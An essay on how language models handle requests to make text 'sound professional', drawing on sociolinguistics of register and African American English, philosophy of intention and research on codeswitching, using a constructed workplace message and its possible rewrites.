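# Asking a language model to "sound professional": register, identity and dialect prejudice in rewriting

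## Register, dialect and what "professional" English signals

Professional English is the English that people associate with offices, institutions and expert work, as in business email, reports and letters to clients. Linguists class it as a register, a way of using language that people associate with a situation, a role or a kind of person. Many people now ask a language model (an AI system that produces text) to make their messages "sound professional". If a message is in a dialect such as African American English (AAE), the variety of English that many Black Americans use, the model can hardly avoid deciding what to do about the dialect as well as the tone, and people disagree about what it should do. Most of the terms used in this disagreement come from sociolinguistics, the study of language in its social setting.

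### Register, dialect and mistakes

A dialect is a variety of a language, shared by a community, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Everybody speaks one, including newsreaders. Everybody also uses several registers, so a nurse writes one way to her sister and another way in a patient's notes, whether she grew up in Glasgow or Atlanta. Roughly, dialect depends on who is using the language and register on the situation, although many people shift towards another dialect at work, and a register can come to signal class or schooling.

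A spelling mistake is a matter of neither register nor dialect. Someone who types "the clietns" would probably correct it on a second look, and no community spells the word that way. A speaker of African American English who writes "she be late" has followed the grammar of the dialect. Checking software may underline both, which makes it easy to treat them alike, but someone who asks a model to "fix" a text may want the typing error corrected and the verb left as it is.

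Standard American English (SAE) is the idealised variety that US schools teach and institutions expect. Linguists count it as a dialect too, though an odd one because few people use it all the time. Agha (2003) makes this point about Standard British English in *The social life of cultural value*, an anthropologist's study of prestige speech in Britain. Standard British English dominates print and public life, but for many of its users it is neither the variety they learned first nor the one they speak most often in casual conversation.

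### The grammar of African American English

The linguist Lisa Green describes African American English (AAE) in the *Survey chapter* of APiCS, an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages. Some African Americans speak AAE natively and others as a second variety, and Green associates it with the working class. It varies by region, and in southwest Louisiana it may share patterns with Louisiana Creole. Its origins are uncertain. The first enslaved Africans in the colonies may have brought a West African pidgin or creole, or captives from the Caribbean may have brought a Caribbean one. Contact with English speakers also varied from plantation to plantation.

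Speakers of all ages use AAE. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent males, especially in inner cities, and Green suspects this focus helped give the public the idea that AAE is slang. Her own examples come from a wider range of life, including one in which the speaker plans to ask "Brother Wall" to play "Bless Ye the Lord" after the scripture reading.

Linguists call AAE rule-governed because its speakers follow regular patterns, including patterns that exclude some sentences. Its best-known feature is habitual "be", which marks a recurring event and keeps the same form for every subject and tense. "Sue be singing" means "Sue usually sings". A speaker describing something happening now says "Sue running" or "Sue is running". SAE verbs can mark the same distinction for actions, as in "Sue sings" and "Sue is singing", but not for places and conditions. "Sue is at the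 grocery store" normally means that she is there now, so a speaker of SAE who means that she is often there has to add a word like "often". A speaker of AAE can say "Sue be at the grocery store" without the adverb.

The limits on "be" are as regular as its uses. A speaker can say "Sue don't be singing", but cannot attach the negative to "be" or move "be" to the front to make a question. Another limit comes from its meaning. According to APiCS, "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is acceptable, but the same sentence about a single pool is not. A single pool stays where it was built, so its being there cannot recur, whereas pools in general can turn up behind choir stands in one church after another. Someone who was just failing to conjugate "to be" would have no reason to follow that distinction.

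Some American speech outside AAE also marks habits with a form of "be", as in "If she just be's herself, she'll do fine in the debate". *Habitual be in American English* (2025) finds that this rare construction patterns differently enough from the AAE form that it is unlikely to be a borrowing. Not every AAE speaker uses habitual "be" constantly. *Rural African American Vernacular English/Invariant be as habitual marker*, an entry in eWAVE, an electronic atlas of varieties of English, rates the form as neither pervasive nor extremely rare in the rural variety. A text may therefore be in AAE without containing habitual "be".

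Stressed "been", which linguists write BIN, places an event or its beginning in the distant past. "Sue BIN singing" can mean that she started long ago and is still singing, or that she took up the habit long ago and still sings from time to time. "Sue BIN sung" means that she sang a long time ago. Ordinary spelling does not show the stress, so a reader who does not know the usage can seriously misread it. In the constructed example "I been sent that form", stress on "been" means that the writer sent the form long ago, perhaps with some impatience at the question. An outsider may well think that somebody sent the form to the writer, and a rewrite based on that reading would turn the sender into the recipient.

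Negative concord is the marking of one negation in several places. The negatives agree with one another and do not cancel out, so "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems." AAE speakers can also move the negated auxiliary to the front. APiCS glosses "No game don't last all night" as "No game lasts all night" and the inverted "Don't no game last all night" as "Not a single game lasts all night." The inverted order looks like a question to an SAE speaker, but the two constructions differ when embedded. Embedded AAE questions omit "if" and "that" ("I meant to ask her did she want it"), while an embedded negative inversion can take "that" and sometimes must take "if" ("Let me know if don't nobody wanna ride the bus").

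The auxiliary "ain't" has more meanings than "isn't". "He ain't leaving" means that he is not leaving, "He ain't leave" that he didn't leave, and "He ain't left" that he hasn't left or didn't leave. The meaning can depend on the form of the verb that follows, and anyone who rewrites the sentence in SAE has to choose one.

### How a way of writing comes to signal a kind of person

This grammar does not explain why "please find attached" sounds competent to many readers and "she be late" does not. Linguists explain it through indexicality, the way a linguistic form points to something in its context. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used "index" for a sign with a real connection to its object, as smoke is an index of fire. The word "I" works partly in this way, since one has to know who is speaking to know whom it refers to. Forms also point to social facts. *Indexicality*, a handbook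 entry by Visakko and Lehtonen, gives the example of car advertisements that use a few words of German abroad. Advertisers use German because people associate it with advanced technology and reliability, not because its structure suits it to selling cars. Similarly, "please find attached" and "here's" can introduce the same document but lead a reader to infer different things about the writer and the occasion.

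These inferences build up in layers. Silverstein's *Indexical order and the dialectics of sociolinguistic life* (2003) introduced the term "indexical order" for this, and Eckert's *Three Waves of Variation Study* (2012), a review of research on variation in speech, describes the steps. First, a group of people becomes noticeable, and a feature of their speech attracts attention. The feature then comes to mark membership of the group on its own. After that, people can use it to evoke qualities they attribute to the group, and with enough repetition the new meaning becomes conventional and open to further use.

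Eckert's textbook case is the linguist William Labov's 1963 study of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. For some years, islanders had been giving up their old local pronunciation of the vowel in words like "ride" for the mainland one, but Labov found that some speakers were reversing the change. The fishing community led this reversal, as mainland-controlled tourism threatened its hold on the local economy. The old pronunciation, which had marked a speaker as an islander, came to signal a particular kind of islander, one with a claim to authenticity.

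A phrase might come to sound "professional" in roughly the following way. Officials and office workers write "at your earliest convenience" because their colleagues do. Other people notice this, and because they think of such workers as educated, reliable and self-controlled, they begin to associate the phrase with those qualities. A job applicant who has never worked in an office can then use it to claim those qualities, and a comedian can use it to mock them. Habitual "be" can go through the same steps with a worse result. It first marks a speaker as a member of a Black speech community. A listener with a low opinion of that community then hears the verb as a sign of carelessness or poor education, although it marks a distinction in AAE that is expressed with adverbs in SAE.

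Eckert recounts the linguist Qing Zhang's work on how a professional style formed among young managers in foreign-owned financial firms in Beijing. The managers' market value depended on seeming cosmopolitan, and they adopted a way of pronouncing tones associated with Hong Kong and Taiwan, which managers in state-owned firms never used. They also played down a local "r" sound that people linked with the smooth operator of the Beijing streets, and avoided another local pronunciation that suggested an idler. Their style sounded businesslike because it resembled the speech of some groups and differed from that of others, and clarity had little to do with it.

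Agha uses "enregisterment" for the larger process by which a set of forms becomes recognisable across a society as a register with a typical speaker. His example is Received Pronunciation (RP), the prestige accent of England. In the 17th century, English had no widely recognised standard of pronunciation. By the end of the 19th, RP gave access to the upper ranks of government and the military. Agha attributes its spread to the circulation of messages about speech, from which people learned to associate sounds with characters they might want to resemble or avoid. He cites estimates that no more than 3% of Britons fully command the accent, although nearly everyone can recognise it. In experiments by the psychologist Howard Giles in the early 1970s, listeners heard recordings in different accents and judged the RP speakers to be more intelligent, ambitious and confident, but less good-natured.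 They also judged them to be cleaner, taller and better looking, although they had only heard their voices. Researchers have since put a comparable question to language models.

Much of the demand for help with professional English probably comes from people who can recognise the register but cannot produce it. Agha quotes a Glaswegian who wished he had taken elocution lessons because, when meeting people at work, "I feel as if I'm lower when it comes to speaking". In a survey in West Wirral, in the north of England, 81% of respondents endorsed RP, and 29% claimed to use it when they did not. "Professional" resembles everyday labels in Agha's collection, such as "talking proper" and "talking posh". These labels name a manner that a person can adopt, but do not identify the people who originally spoke that way.

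A named register need not match how anyone actually speaks or writes. Gal (2018), in *Registers in Circulation*, describes registers as sets of forms that people feel "belong together" and associate with contrasting types of speaker. She retells the anthropologist Miyako Inoue's history of "Japanese women's language", which male intellectuals assembled largely in print in the early twentieth century and which did not record the speech of any real women. "Professional English" may well be partly a creation of style guides and templates, and working professionals may well write to one another much less formally.

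Gal also describes a case in which recognition of a register decided who got money. In the last decades of socialist Hungary, social workers visited mothers who had applied for extra welfare payments and wrote files on their rooms, children, cooking and how they talked. Women who spoke and behaved in one way received the money and the others did not. Speech was one sign among several, so it is unclear how much it counted by itself, but the social workers did treat a manner of talking as evidence of what sort of person the applicant was.

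The meaning of a form is never quite fixed. Eckert calls the related meanings available for a form at a given time its indexical field, and which of them a listener picks up depends on the setting and the speaker. Her examples include the ending "-ing". Kathryn Campbell-Kibler found that listeners associate "walking" with education, intelligence and formality, and "walkin'" with a lack of them. But when listeners believed the speaker came from the American South, they judged "walking" pretentious, and when they believed the speaker was a northerner, they took "walkin'" for an attempt to be folksy. By the same reasoning, "please be advised" can sound careful and authoritative, or cold, pompous or evasive. Adding the phrase in a rewrite doesn't determine which of these a given reader will hear, because that depends partly on what the reader believes about the writer.

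Standard language ideology is the belief that one idealised variety of a language is inherently better or more correct than the others. Someone can accept that employers prefer SAE and that a widely taught written standard is useful without holding this belief, because both facts depend on how many people learned the variety and who they are. Agha describes how people lose sight of this dependence on social circumstances. They come to treat a privileged group's speech as the model, or academies, school boards and dictionaries endorse certain forms as an impersonal standard, until the arrangement seems natural. The grammar of AAE is direct evidence against the belief, since a dialect with its own rules is not a failed attempt at another dialect. A softer position holds that AAE is a perfectly good language but inappropriate at work, and some critics reply that this still ranks speakers.

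### One message and four rewrites

An invented message lets us vary dialect and formality separately. Suppose an employee of a social services agency writes to a manager about the software staff use to register new clients: "The intake system be down on Fridays, and ain't nobody told the clients."

Both halves fit Green's description. Habitual "be" can come before any type of predicate, including places and conditions. Her datapoint in the same atlas, *African American English/Uses of the habitual marker*, has a close parallel with adjectives: "Some of them be big and some of them be small." The singular subject doesn't cause the difficulty it did in the baptismal-pool example, because a computer system can go down repeatedly. "Ain't nobody told the clients" puts the negated auxiliary first, as "Don't no game last all night" does, and has one negative meaning: not a single person told them,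 or has told them.

| What changes | Constructed rewrite |
|---|---|
| Dialect changed, formality kept | The intake system's usually down on Fridays, and nobody's told the clients. |
| Formality raised, dialect kept | Please note that the client intake system be down on Fridays, and ain't nobody notified the clients. |
| Both changed | Please note that the client intake system is usually unavailable on Fridays and that no one has notified the clients. |
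| Careless | The intake system is down, and no one has notified the clients. |

The version that changes only the dialect is still a chatty note to a colleague, with contractions and the plain verb "told". It would satisfy a teacher of SAE grammar but might not satisfy a manager who wanted something to forward to the board. The version that raises formality and keeps the dialect has an opening formula and a verb, "notified", that are typical of business letters, and it still uses "be" to mark a recurring fault. The sentence is grammatical in AAE, but AAE speakers may or may not want to send it.

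The careless version is fluent, correct SAE, but it misstates what the employee meant. A manager who reads it will think that the system has failed today and call a technician, when the employee was reporting a pattern that has gone on for weeks and that the agency could plan around. The error comes from reading "be" as a slip for "is" and dropping "on Fridays" as a detail. If the reviser had kept "on Fridays", the manager could still have learned from "is down on Fridays" that the problem recurs, though the phrase could pass for a scheduled closure. If the employee had written only "The intake system be down", only "be" would have shown that the problem recurs, and that is the word a hasty reviser is most likely to correct. The careful rewrites express its meaning with "usually".

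Dialect can affect how formal a sentence sounds, although the table makes the two look independent. The formal AAE version contains "ain't", which speakers of many dialects use and readers widely hear as informal wherever it occurs, so it clashes with "please note". A writer could avoid the word and keep the AAE syntax with "didn't nobody notify the clients", which has the same form as a sentence in APiCS, "didn't none of the children see anything".

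Several English forms vary with both class and formality. Eckert reports that in Labov's 1966 study of New York City, speakers of higher social class pronounced "thing" with a "t" less often, and each speaker did so less as the task went from casual talk to formal talk to reading aloud. She lists multiple negation and "walkin'" among the other forms that follow the class hierarchy, and says that speakers generally moved towards standard forms when they took more care. A reader who has met such forms mostly in relaxed speech, and SAE mostly in official letters, will tend to hear a change towards SAE as more formal even when nothing else in the sentence has changed. To that reader, the formal AAE version may sound like a mixture of two registers, while someone who has heard AAE in sermons has other formal AAE to compare it with.

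## What a person asks for when asking to sound professional

In a rewriting request, a user asks a model to revise text they have already written, rather than answer or continue it. Such requests are common, particularly at work. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that writing was one of the three most common conversation topics overall and the most common at work. National Review, citing the study, reported that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that about two-thirds of all writing messages were requests to modify text the user supplied. If the proportion was similar at work, more than a quarter of work messages were requests to change an existing text.

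These figures are more than a year old, and they don't show how many people wanted to sound professional. The two-thirds includes translation and critique, and some of the text was presumably somebody else's. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of a writing message, but includes no count of such messages. It also reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages, although it remained the most common use at work.

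### One edit under several descriptions

Suppose the agency employee who wrote "The intake system be down on Fridays, and ain't nobody told the clients" pastes the message into a chatbot and types "make this sound professional". We could say that the employee wants to replace some words with others, or that the employee wants the manager to see them as a competent colleague. Both descriptions can be true of a single edit, and the philosophy of action offers an explanation of how.

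Anscombe (1957) argues in *Intention* that one action can have many descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under some of them and not others. Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. He is operating the pump, replenishing a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. He may also be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* puts it, "making a funny shadow on the rock behind him". He can pump intentionally without making the shadow intentionally, but these are all descriptions of the same action. In a passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* quotes, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith, yet sawing Smith's plank is the same act as sawing the plank in front of him.

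Anscombe finds the intentional descriptions by asking "Why?" as a request for the man's reason for acting. If he answers "I didn't know I was doing that", the action was not intentional under that description. If he gives a purpose, or even says "for no particular reason", it was. Purposes often form a series. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, explains that someone reasoning from an end to the means goes through the same series in reverse.

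We can also ask the employee why "be down" should become "is usually unavailable". The employee wants the message to read like office English so that the manager takes the report seriously. If we ask why that matters, the employee might say that clients keep turning up on Fridays for nothing, or that a supervisor's post is coming open in the spring. Either answer fits the request and the change of verb, but the two would justify different changes to the rest of the message.

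The employee is also leaving the work to something else, as in another of Anscombe's examples. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the wife's list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A rewriting request works like the wife's list. When a model turns the employee's message into "The intake system is down, and no one has notified the clients", the mistake is in the rewrite, however fluent it is. But the word "professional" specifies very little, so the model has to work out what the employee is asking for.

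*The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) retells the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of what a shared culture contributes to an action. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. The movements are the same, but the second boy's is a wink because he makes it on purpose, among people who share a code in which it counts as a conspiratorial signal. The wink is not a second act added to the contraction. A third boy might contract his eyelid to make fun of the wink, and might practise at home in front of a mirror. A "thin description" of any of these boys covers only the eyelid movement, while a "thick description" covers what he is doing, such as winking or making fun of a wink.

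A thin description of the employee's edit is that "is usually unavailable" replaced "be down". A thick description is that the employee is trying to come across as a competent colleague. Changing a verb can count as such an attempt only because readers already associate phrases like the new one with competent office workers. Someone writing a mock memo about the office biscuit tin, the counterpart of Ryle's parodist, could type the same request, but the stiffest and most pompous phrases would suit them best.

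### Wording, reader and persona

Someone who asks a model to "make this sound professional" may want to change the wording of the message, its effect on a particular reader, or the sort of person the writer appears to be. They may want all three, and one edit is often enough. The distinction matters because each request permits the model to change different things.

On the wording reading, the user wants some linguistic features replaced by others. Anybody can check the result by looking at the text, and "Please note that the client intake system is usually unavailable on Fridays and that no one has notified the clients" would satisfy the request. On this reading, the model should change only the form, keeping everything the employee reported, including the fact that the fault recurs, and adding no apology or proposed repair. It is less clear which forms the employee wants changed. The word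 "professional" doesn't show whether the user considers "be" and "ain't" unprofessional or just finds the note too chatty, in which case they may not want those forms removed.

On the audience reading, the user wants the message to have the intended effect on its reader. The best-known account of how people adjust their own language to an audience comes from the linguist Allan Bell. *Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984) argues that style is essentially a speaker's response to an audience. Speakers adjust mainly to the person they are addressing and less, but still regularly, to third parties who may be listening. Topic and setting matter because people associate them with kinds of addressee. Bell applies the account to choices between dialects as well as to small differences of pronunciation, so it covers a speaker of AAE who moves towards SAE when addressing a manager.

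Bell argued against the view that style depends on how much attention people pay to their own speech. He reanalysed an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, in which speakers sat either facing the interviewer or facing away, with or without white noise in headphones that stopped them from hearing themselves. For one speaker, the standard pronunciation of the "th" in words like "thing" dropped from 96% to 72% when he faced away without the noise, and from 86% to 77% with it. The noise had no consistent effect on that sound. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one man, and for the "th" in words like "them" the noise made more difference than the seating. Bell's own research on radio is more persuasive. Newscasters in New Zealand who read for two stations from the same studios, sometimes alternating through the day, consistently changed style with the station. They can hardly have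 paid more attention to their speech for one station than for the other. Bell also uses data on a travel agent in Cardiff, whose pronunciation of "t" between vowels moved towards that of each client's occupational class.

If the employee is asking for what these speakers were doing, the right edit depends on the manager. A manager who writes short, friendly notes in SAE might respond best to an informal sentence such as "The intake system's usually down on Fridays, and nobody's told the clients". If the manager also speaks AAE and the two usually write to each other in it, the original message may already be the best version. If the manager is likely to forward the message to the board, its members are also part of the audience and may need to be told what the intake system is. Under the audience reading, the model can therefore go well beyond swapping one form for another and change the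 message's length, order and emphasis. That latitude also increases the risk that the model will invent facts. "Clients who come in on Fridays usually can't register" would probably get a quicker response than a sentence about software, but the employee never wrote that clients come in on Fridays, so the model would have to check.

A model usually knows little about the reader, and may fall back on a general idea of what readers like. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people played a human resources officer in a game and wrote emails to deal with five awkward situations, such as refusing a new employee a private office. When language models rewrote these emails, they made them more formal and more empathetic, and they made the largest changes to emails that were furthest from that style. In the private-office case, emails written entirely by GPT-4o and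 Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 40% of the time, while human emails rewritten by these models succeeded nearly always. But GPT-4o judged success and models played the recipients, so this isn't evidence about human readers. The models used as judges also disagreed. Smaller models judged refusals more favorably when they reminded the employee of his higher salary, and larger models judged them less favorably. Using the same warm, formal tone for everyone may satisfy the wording reading and still be wrong for a given manager.

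In what Bell calls referee design, a speaker shifts away from the addressee's style and towards that of an absent group the speaker wants to identify with. An employee who sends careful corporate English to a manager who replies in lower case with no punctuation may be doing this. The employee may know that the styles differ and want to write that way anyway.

On the persona reading, the user wants to appear as a certain kind of person. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) separated several roles that the word "speaker" can cover. The "animator" produces the sounds, the "author" selects the sentiments and the words, and the "principal" is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. One person often fills all three roles, but not always. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech live, the interpreter is the animator, a speechwriter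 may be the author of the original, and the politician is still the principal.

After a rewrite, the model is at least partly the author because it chose many of the words, but the employee who sends the message is the principal. Small changes in wording can therefore change what the employee has to answer for. Softening "Ain't nobody told the clients" to "the clients may not have been notified" turns something the employee claimed to know into a guess. Adding "we have noticed" makes the employee speak for colleagues who may not have noticed anything.

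Goffman adds that a principal acts in some social capacity, as a member of a group or the holder of an office, and that people who choose a capacity for themselves partly choose one for their listeners too. "I am writing to formally notify you that the client intake system is usually unavailable on Fridays" casts the manager as an official being put on notice. The employee may have meant only to give a friendly warning, and the manager may wonder why the employee is suddenly documenting the problem.

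Under the persona reading, the changes a model may make depend on who the employee wants to be. Someone hoping for the supervisor's post might welcome "I have noticed that the client intake system is usually unavailable on Fridays and that no one has notified the clients. I can draft a notice." The offer to draft a notice helps make the right impression but also commits the employee to work, so the model should suggest it and let the employee decide. Another employee might want the manager to see a capable Black professional who doesn't put on a different voice for the office. For that person, "The client intake system be down on Fridays, and didn't nobody notify the clients" may be the better rewrite, and the SAE version may be a failure even if the manager would have preferred it. The persona reading can therefore support either replacing the dialect or keeping it, and the word "professional"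 doesn't indicate which the employee wants.

### Checking tone with a chatbot

People ask for these social effects even when dialect isn't the issue. In Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it*, several professional women describe running work messages through chatbots, and their complaints are about tone, not grammar. People have told Alice Chan, a marketing professional in San Francisco who comes from the UK, that she is too direct. She writes her own emails and then asks ChatGPT how someone might receive them, which it can answer without rewriting them.

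Jennifer Borchardt, a consultant, gives the chatbot a draft and the recipient's LinkedIn profile and asks for a version tailored to that person. This is close to Bell's audience design, except that the profile provides the information the travel agent could get from talking to a client in person. She has also used chatbots to sound more "conciliatory" and at the same time more confident. Angela Tran, who works in public relations, is concerned with how she will come across: "I don't want to come off as too pushy". Tailoring a message to its reader and managing how the writer comes across are hard to separate, because whether Tran seems pushy depends partly on who is reading. Borchardt says that one reader may find a message aggressive where another finds it assertive.

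Borchardt reports faster and more positive replies since she started asking for a persona, but she also says "I wish I didn't have to do it". These few accounts show that some users have a particular reader or impression in mind and say so plainly. We can't infer from them how common the practice is, because a reporter chose these people for having something to say about tone.

### Users who only want the errors fixed

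Someone could fairly object that this reads too much into an ordinary request. A nurse who types "make this professional" under a note about shift cover may only want "clietns" corrected to "clients". She has no persona in mind and would be baffled to learn that she was asking for a social identity. Anscombe's account seems to support this objection, because an action is not intentional under a description if the agent could sincerely respond to it with "I didn't know I was doing that".

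People can want a social effect without having a theory of it. The boy in Ryle's example can wink without being able to explain what a code is. If we ask the nurse why she wants the spelling fixed, she may well say "so I don't look careless", which is already a wish about how other people will see her. She need not have reasoned this out before she typed. Anscombe thought it absurd to suppose that people recite their practical reasoning in full. She set it out to describe an order among the things a person does and wants, not to record what goes through the person's head.

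Anscombe also supplies something like a test. If someone accepts that an action won't bring about a result and does it anyway, we can't say they are doing it in order to bring about that result. Suppose we tell the nurse that the corrected note will strike her manager as cold and a little evasive. If she says "then leave it how it was", the impression on her manager was part of what she wanted. If she says that she just wants the words spelled right, it wasn't, and the objection is correct about her. Both kinds of user surely exist, but we can't tell from the usage figures how many there are of each, because the figures count every sort of edit together.

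The objection also holds, more or less completely, for narrower requests. A person who writes "fix the typos" or "check the spelling" has said which corrections they want, and a model that then raises the formality or rebuilds the grammar has made changes they didn't ask for. People may also want a text corrected for reasons that have little to do with how they look, as when a nurse has written a wrong digit in a dosage.

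A speaker of AAE who asks for a professional version may get one that makes them sound less like other people in their community, but it doesn't follow that they asked for that effect. They may not have realised it would happen, or they may have foreseen it and put up with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses how much weight Anscombe put on the difference between what people intend and what they merely foresee. But she did not think people could draw that line wherever they liked, and she found it absurd that someone could escape an intention by privately telling himself that he was aiming at something else. A user's "I only want it fixed" is good evidence of what the user wants, but it can be wrong. Someone who criticises the rewrite for removing the dialect is criticising its effects, and needs further evidence to claim that the user wanted them.

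A model that guesses the user's purpose correctly still isn't authorised to pursue it by any means. The employee wants the manager to act, and a sentence about the agency's legal duty to its clients might make that happen within the hour, but the employee didn't write that sentence and would have to defend it. It is probably safest to let the wording reading limit what the model changes unasked, and to use what the model knows about the reader and the persona to choose among the remaining edits. That works well enough for "told" and "notified". It doesn't settle whether "be" should stay, because the dialect is itself part of the wording, and a model that returns only one version makes that choice for the employee.

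## The view that a rewrite should give users the standard English readers reward

A model that returns only one version of the employee's message could use SAE. The employee asked for something professional, and the manager and the board probably associate professional writing with SAE, so "Please note that the client intake system is usually unavailable on Fridays" is the version most likely to work. Someone can hold this view without believing that SAE is the better language, because it is only about what a user's readers reward.

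The main argument for this view is that the user bears the consequences when a model does otherwise. Suppose a model leaves an AAE use of "be" in a cover letter out of respect for the dialect, and a recruiter takes it for a mistake and rejects the applicant. The applicant has then lost an interview because of a principle the model's designers chose to act on. The applicant may share that principle, but asking for help with a cover letter doesn't mean agreeing to risk an interview for it.

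Supporters can add that users can more easily correct a model that wrongly switches to SAE than one that wrongly keeps the dialect. An employee who wanted to keep "be" will see straight away that it has gone and can ask for it back. But if the employee wanted SAE and isn't sure which forms an SAE reader will object to, they may not notice one that the model left in, though their manager will. This is a reason to use SAE when the user has given no other sign of what they want, but not to override someone who asks to keep the dialect, because the view starts from the user's own goal.

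### Delpit's case for teaching the codes of power

The educator Lisa Delpit made a similar argument about schools in the 1980s, and *Skills and Other Dilemmas of a Progressive Black Educator* (Delpit, 1986) describes how she came to it. After training in progressive methods, she taught at a Philadelphia school where 60% of the children were Black and poor and 40% were white and well-to-do. She threw out the desks, set up learning stations and had the children write their own books. Her white students progressed quickly. Some of her Black students learned to read, but none as quickly as the white students. Over six years she went back to handwriting practice and writing on the board, and her Black students seemed to improve steadily, although they still lagged behind. This is one teacher's recollection, with no comparison class, and Delpit writes that the experience puzzled and hurt her.

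Years later a friend called Cathy, also a Black teacher, attacked a local writing project that wanted children to become "fluent" before they learned the conventions of standard prose. She thought her students were already fluent, because they wrote rap songs all the time. One of them was brilliant but could not get an SAT score that any halfway decent college would consider. White children, she said, would learn to write a conventional sentence whatever the school did, because their parents would make sure of it.

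Delpit develops the point in "The Silenced Dialogue", a 1988 essay excerpted in New Learning Online's *Lisa Delpit on Power and Pedagogy*. She argues that a "culture of power" has its own codes for talking, writing, dressing and dealing with people, which reflect the culture of those who hold power. Middle-class children absorb these codes at home. Other people learn them more easily if someone states them outright, but those who hold power are often the least aware that the codes exist. One doctoral student told Delpit about a writing class in which the professor had students edit one another's papers. The student had come for "structure, the more formal language", and thought the professor couldn't teach. Delpit objects that such students still have to answer for rules nobody has told them.

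A person who types "make this sound professional" may likewise know that readers apply a code without knowing quite what is in it. In *Teachers, Culture, and Power*, Miner interviews Delpit about the consequences. Delpit prefers the term "edited English", meaning the English of published books, which nobody exactly speaks. Without it, she says, she would not have succeeded in graduate school or been invited to the interview. She calls the tests and admissions decisions that stop people from moving up "gatekeeping points". If a teacher thinks a test is unfair and declines to prepare students for it, the students are the ones who can't get past it. The argument about the cover letter is very similar. Delpit also describes learning the rules as a way to "cheat the system", since the system sorts people partly by whether they know them.

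She keeps this position in her later work. In an extract published by Rethinking Schools as *Multiplication Is for White People*, she says that what schools call basic literacy skills, such as punctuation and grammar, are typically middle-class conventions, and that all children need to know them.

Delpit's argument only partly supports this view, because she wanted students to learn the code, and a rewrite can supply the finished sentence without teaching anything. She also wanted them to learn that the code is arbitrary. She admires Martha Demientieff, a Native Alaskan teacher who put phrases from her students' own writing on one half of a bulletin board, labeled "Our Heritage Language", and their equivalents in "Formal English" on the other. The class spent a long time discussing what was good about the heritage phrases before Demientieff explained that other people would judge the students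 by the formal ones. The students also held a formal dinner at which they spoke only Formal English, and a picnic at which they couldn't use it.

A model could do something similar by returning the employee's sentence next to the SAE version, with a note that many SAE readers take "be" for an error and that "usually" conveys the same meaning. Someone with forty emails to answer might well prefer to skip the note. It is also unclear how much anyone would learn from it. Delpit was taught in graduate school that people pick up a new dialect by interacting with its speakers, not through constant correction. Yet her mother and teachers had corrected every other word she said, and she learned SAE.

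Delpit also told Miner that reformers have to change what the gatekeepers demand as well as what happens in the early grades. She passed on a colleague's story about a party where Black people are locked outside. The hosts let in two of the loudest, who then have to decide whether to sit down at the table or prop the door open. According to The Nation's *An Interview With Lisa Delpit on Educating ‘Other People’s Children’*, she was troubled by the school reform movement that later took up skills teaching, although it shared many of her commitments. A supporter of SAE rewrites can agree with all of this and still argue that the applicant needs a cover letter that meets employers' current demands.

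### Experiments on codeswitching and professionalism

The argument fails if readers don't reward SAE. Much of the relevant research is about codeswitching, which here means changing one's speech or self-presentation to fit the norms of a dominant group. In linguistics, where the term began, it means using several languages in one conversation. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Code Switching?*, the researcher Darin Johnson says that people of all races change how they communicate from one context to another, but he distinguishes this from switching to protect oneself from discrimination.

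McCluney, Durkee and colleagues (2021), in *To be, or not to be…Black*, tested whether codeswitching makes a Black employee seem more professional. Black and White Americans imagined that they had just joined a law firm and listened to a voicemail from a fictional Black coworker. Ellwood (2021), in *Black employees are perceived as more professional when they adjust their behavior*, reports that men heard from "Lamar Matthew Jackson" and women from "La'Keisha Renee Jackson", who explained how to succeed at the firm. The researchers varied the sound of the voice and what the coworker said about their choice of name, hairstyle and style of speech, so that one version of the coworker had adjusted to White norms and the other had not. Participants rated how professional the coworker was and how likely to succeed.

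Both Black and White participants rated the codeswitching coworker as more professional, and in the voicemail study the participants' race made no difference to their ratings. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new participants and an email instead of a voicemail. Both groups again rated the codeswitcher as more professional, but Black participants rated the coworker who didn't codeswitch as more professional than White participants did. Each study had separate samples of men and women, with roughly 140 to 230 people in each. The effect in the voicemail study was statistically significant for both men and women, but that doesn't mean it was large.

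The experiments have an obvious weakness as evidence about dialect. They varied name and hairstyle along with speech, so the ratings cannot show how much of the penalty was for speech. The coworker in *To be, or not to be…Black* also described the adjustments to a new colleague, which people who codeswitch at work seldom do, so participants may have been responding partly to the coworker's stated willingness to fit in. A "style of speech" can also differ in slang or formality as well as in grammar, so even a penalty for speech alone would not necessarily be a penalty for habitual "be".

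Participants did give separate opinions of the three choices. Both groups supported adjusting speech and opposed adjusting one's name. They disagreed about hair. In the email study, Black women were more likely to agree with keeping a natural style, and White women with straightening it. People of both races apparently saw speech as something a colleague may reasonably change for work, and a name as something they shouldn't have to change. This gives the SAE view some support, partly from Black participants. But participants were approving of a choice the coworker had made, and a model that changes the dialect without asking doesn't give the user that choice.

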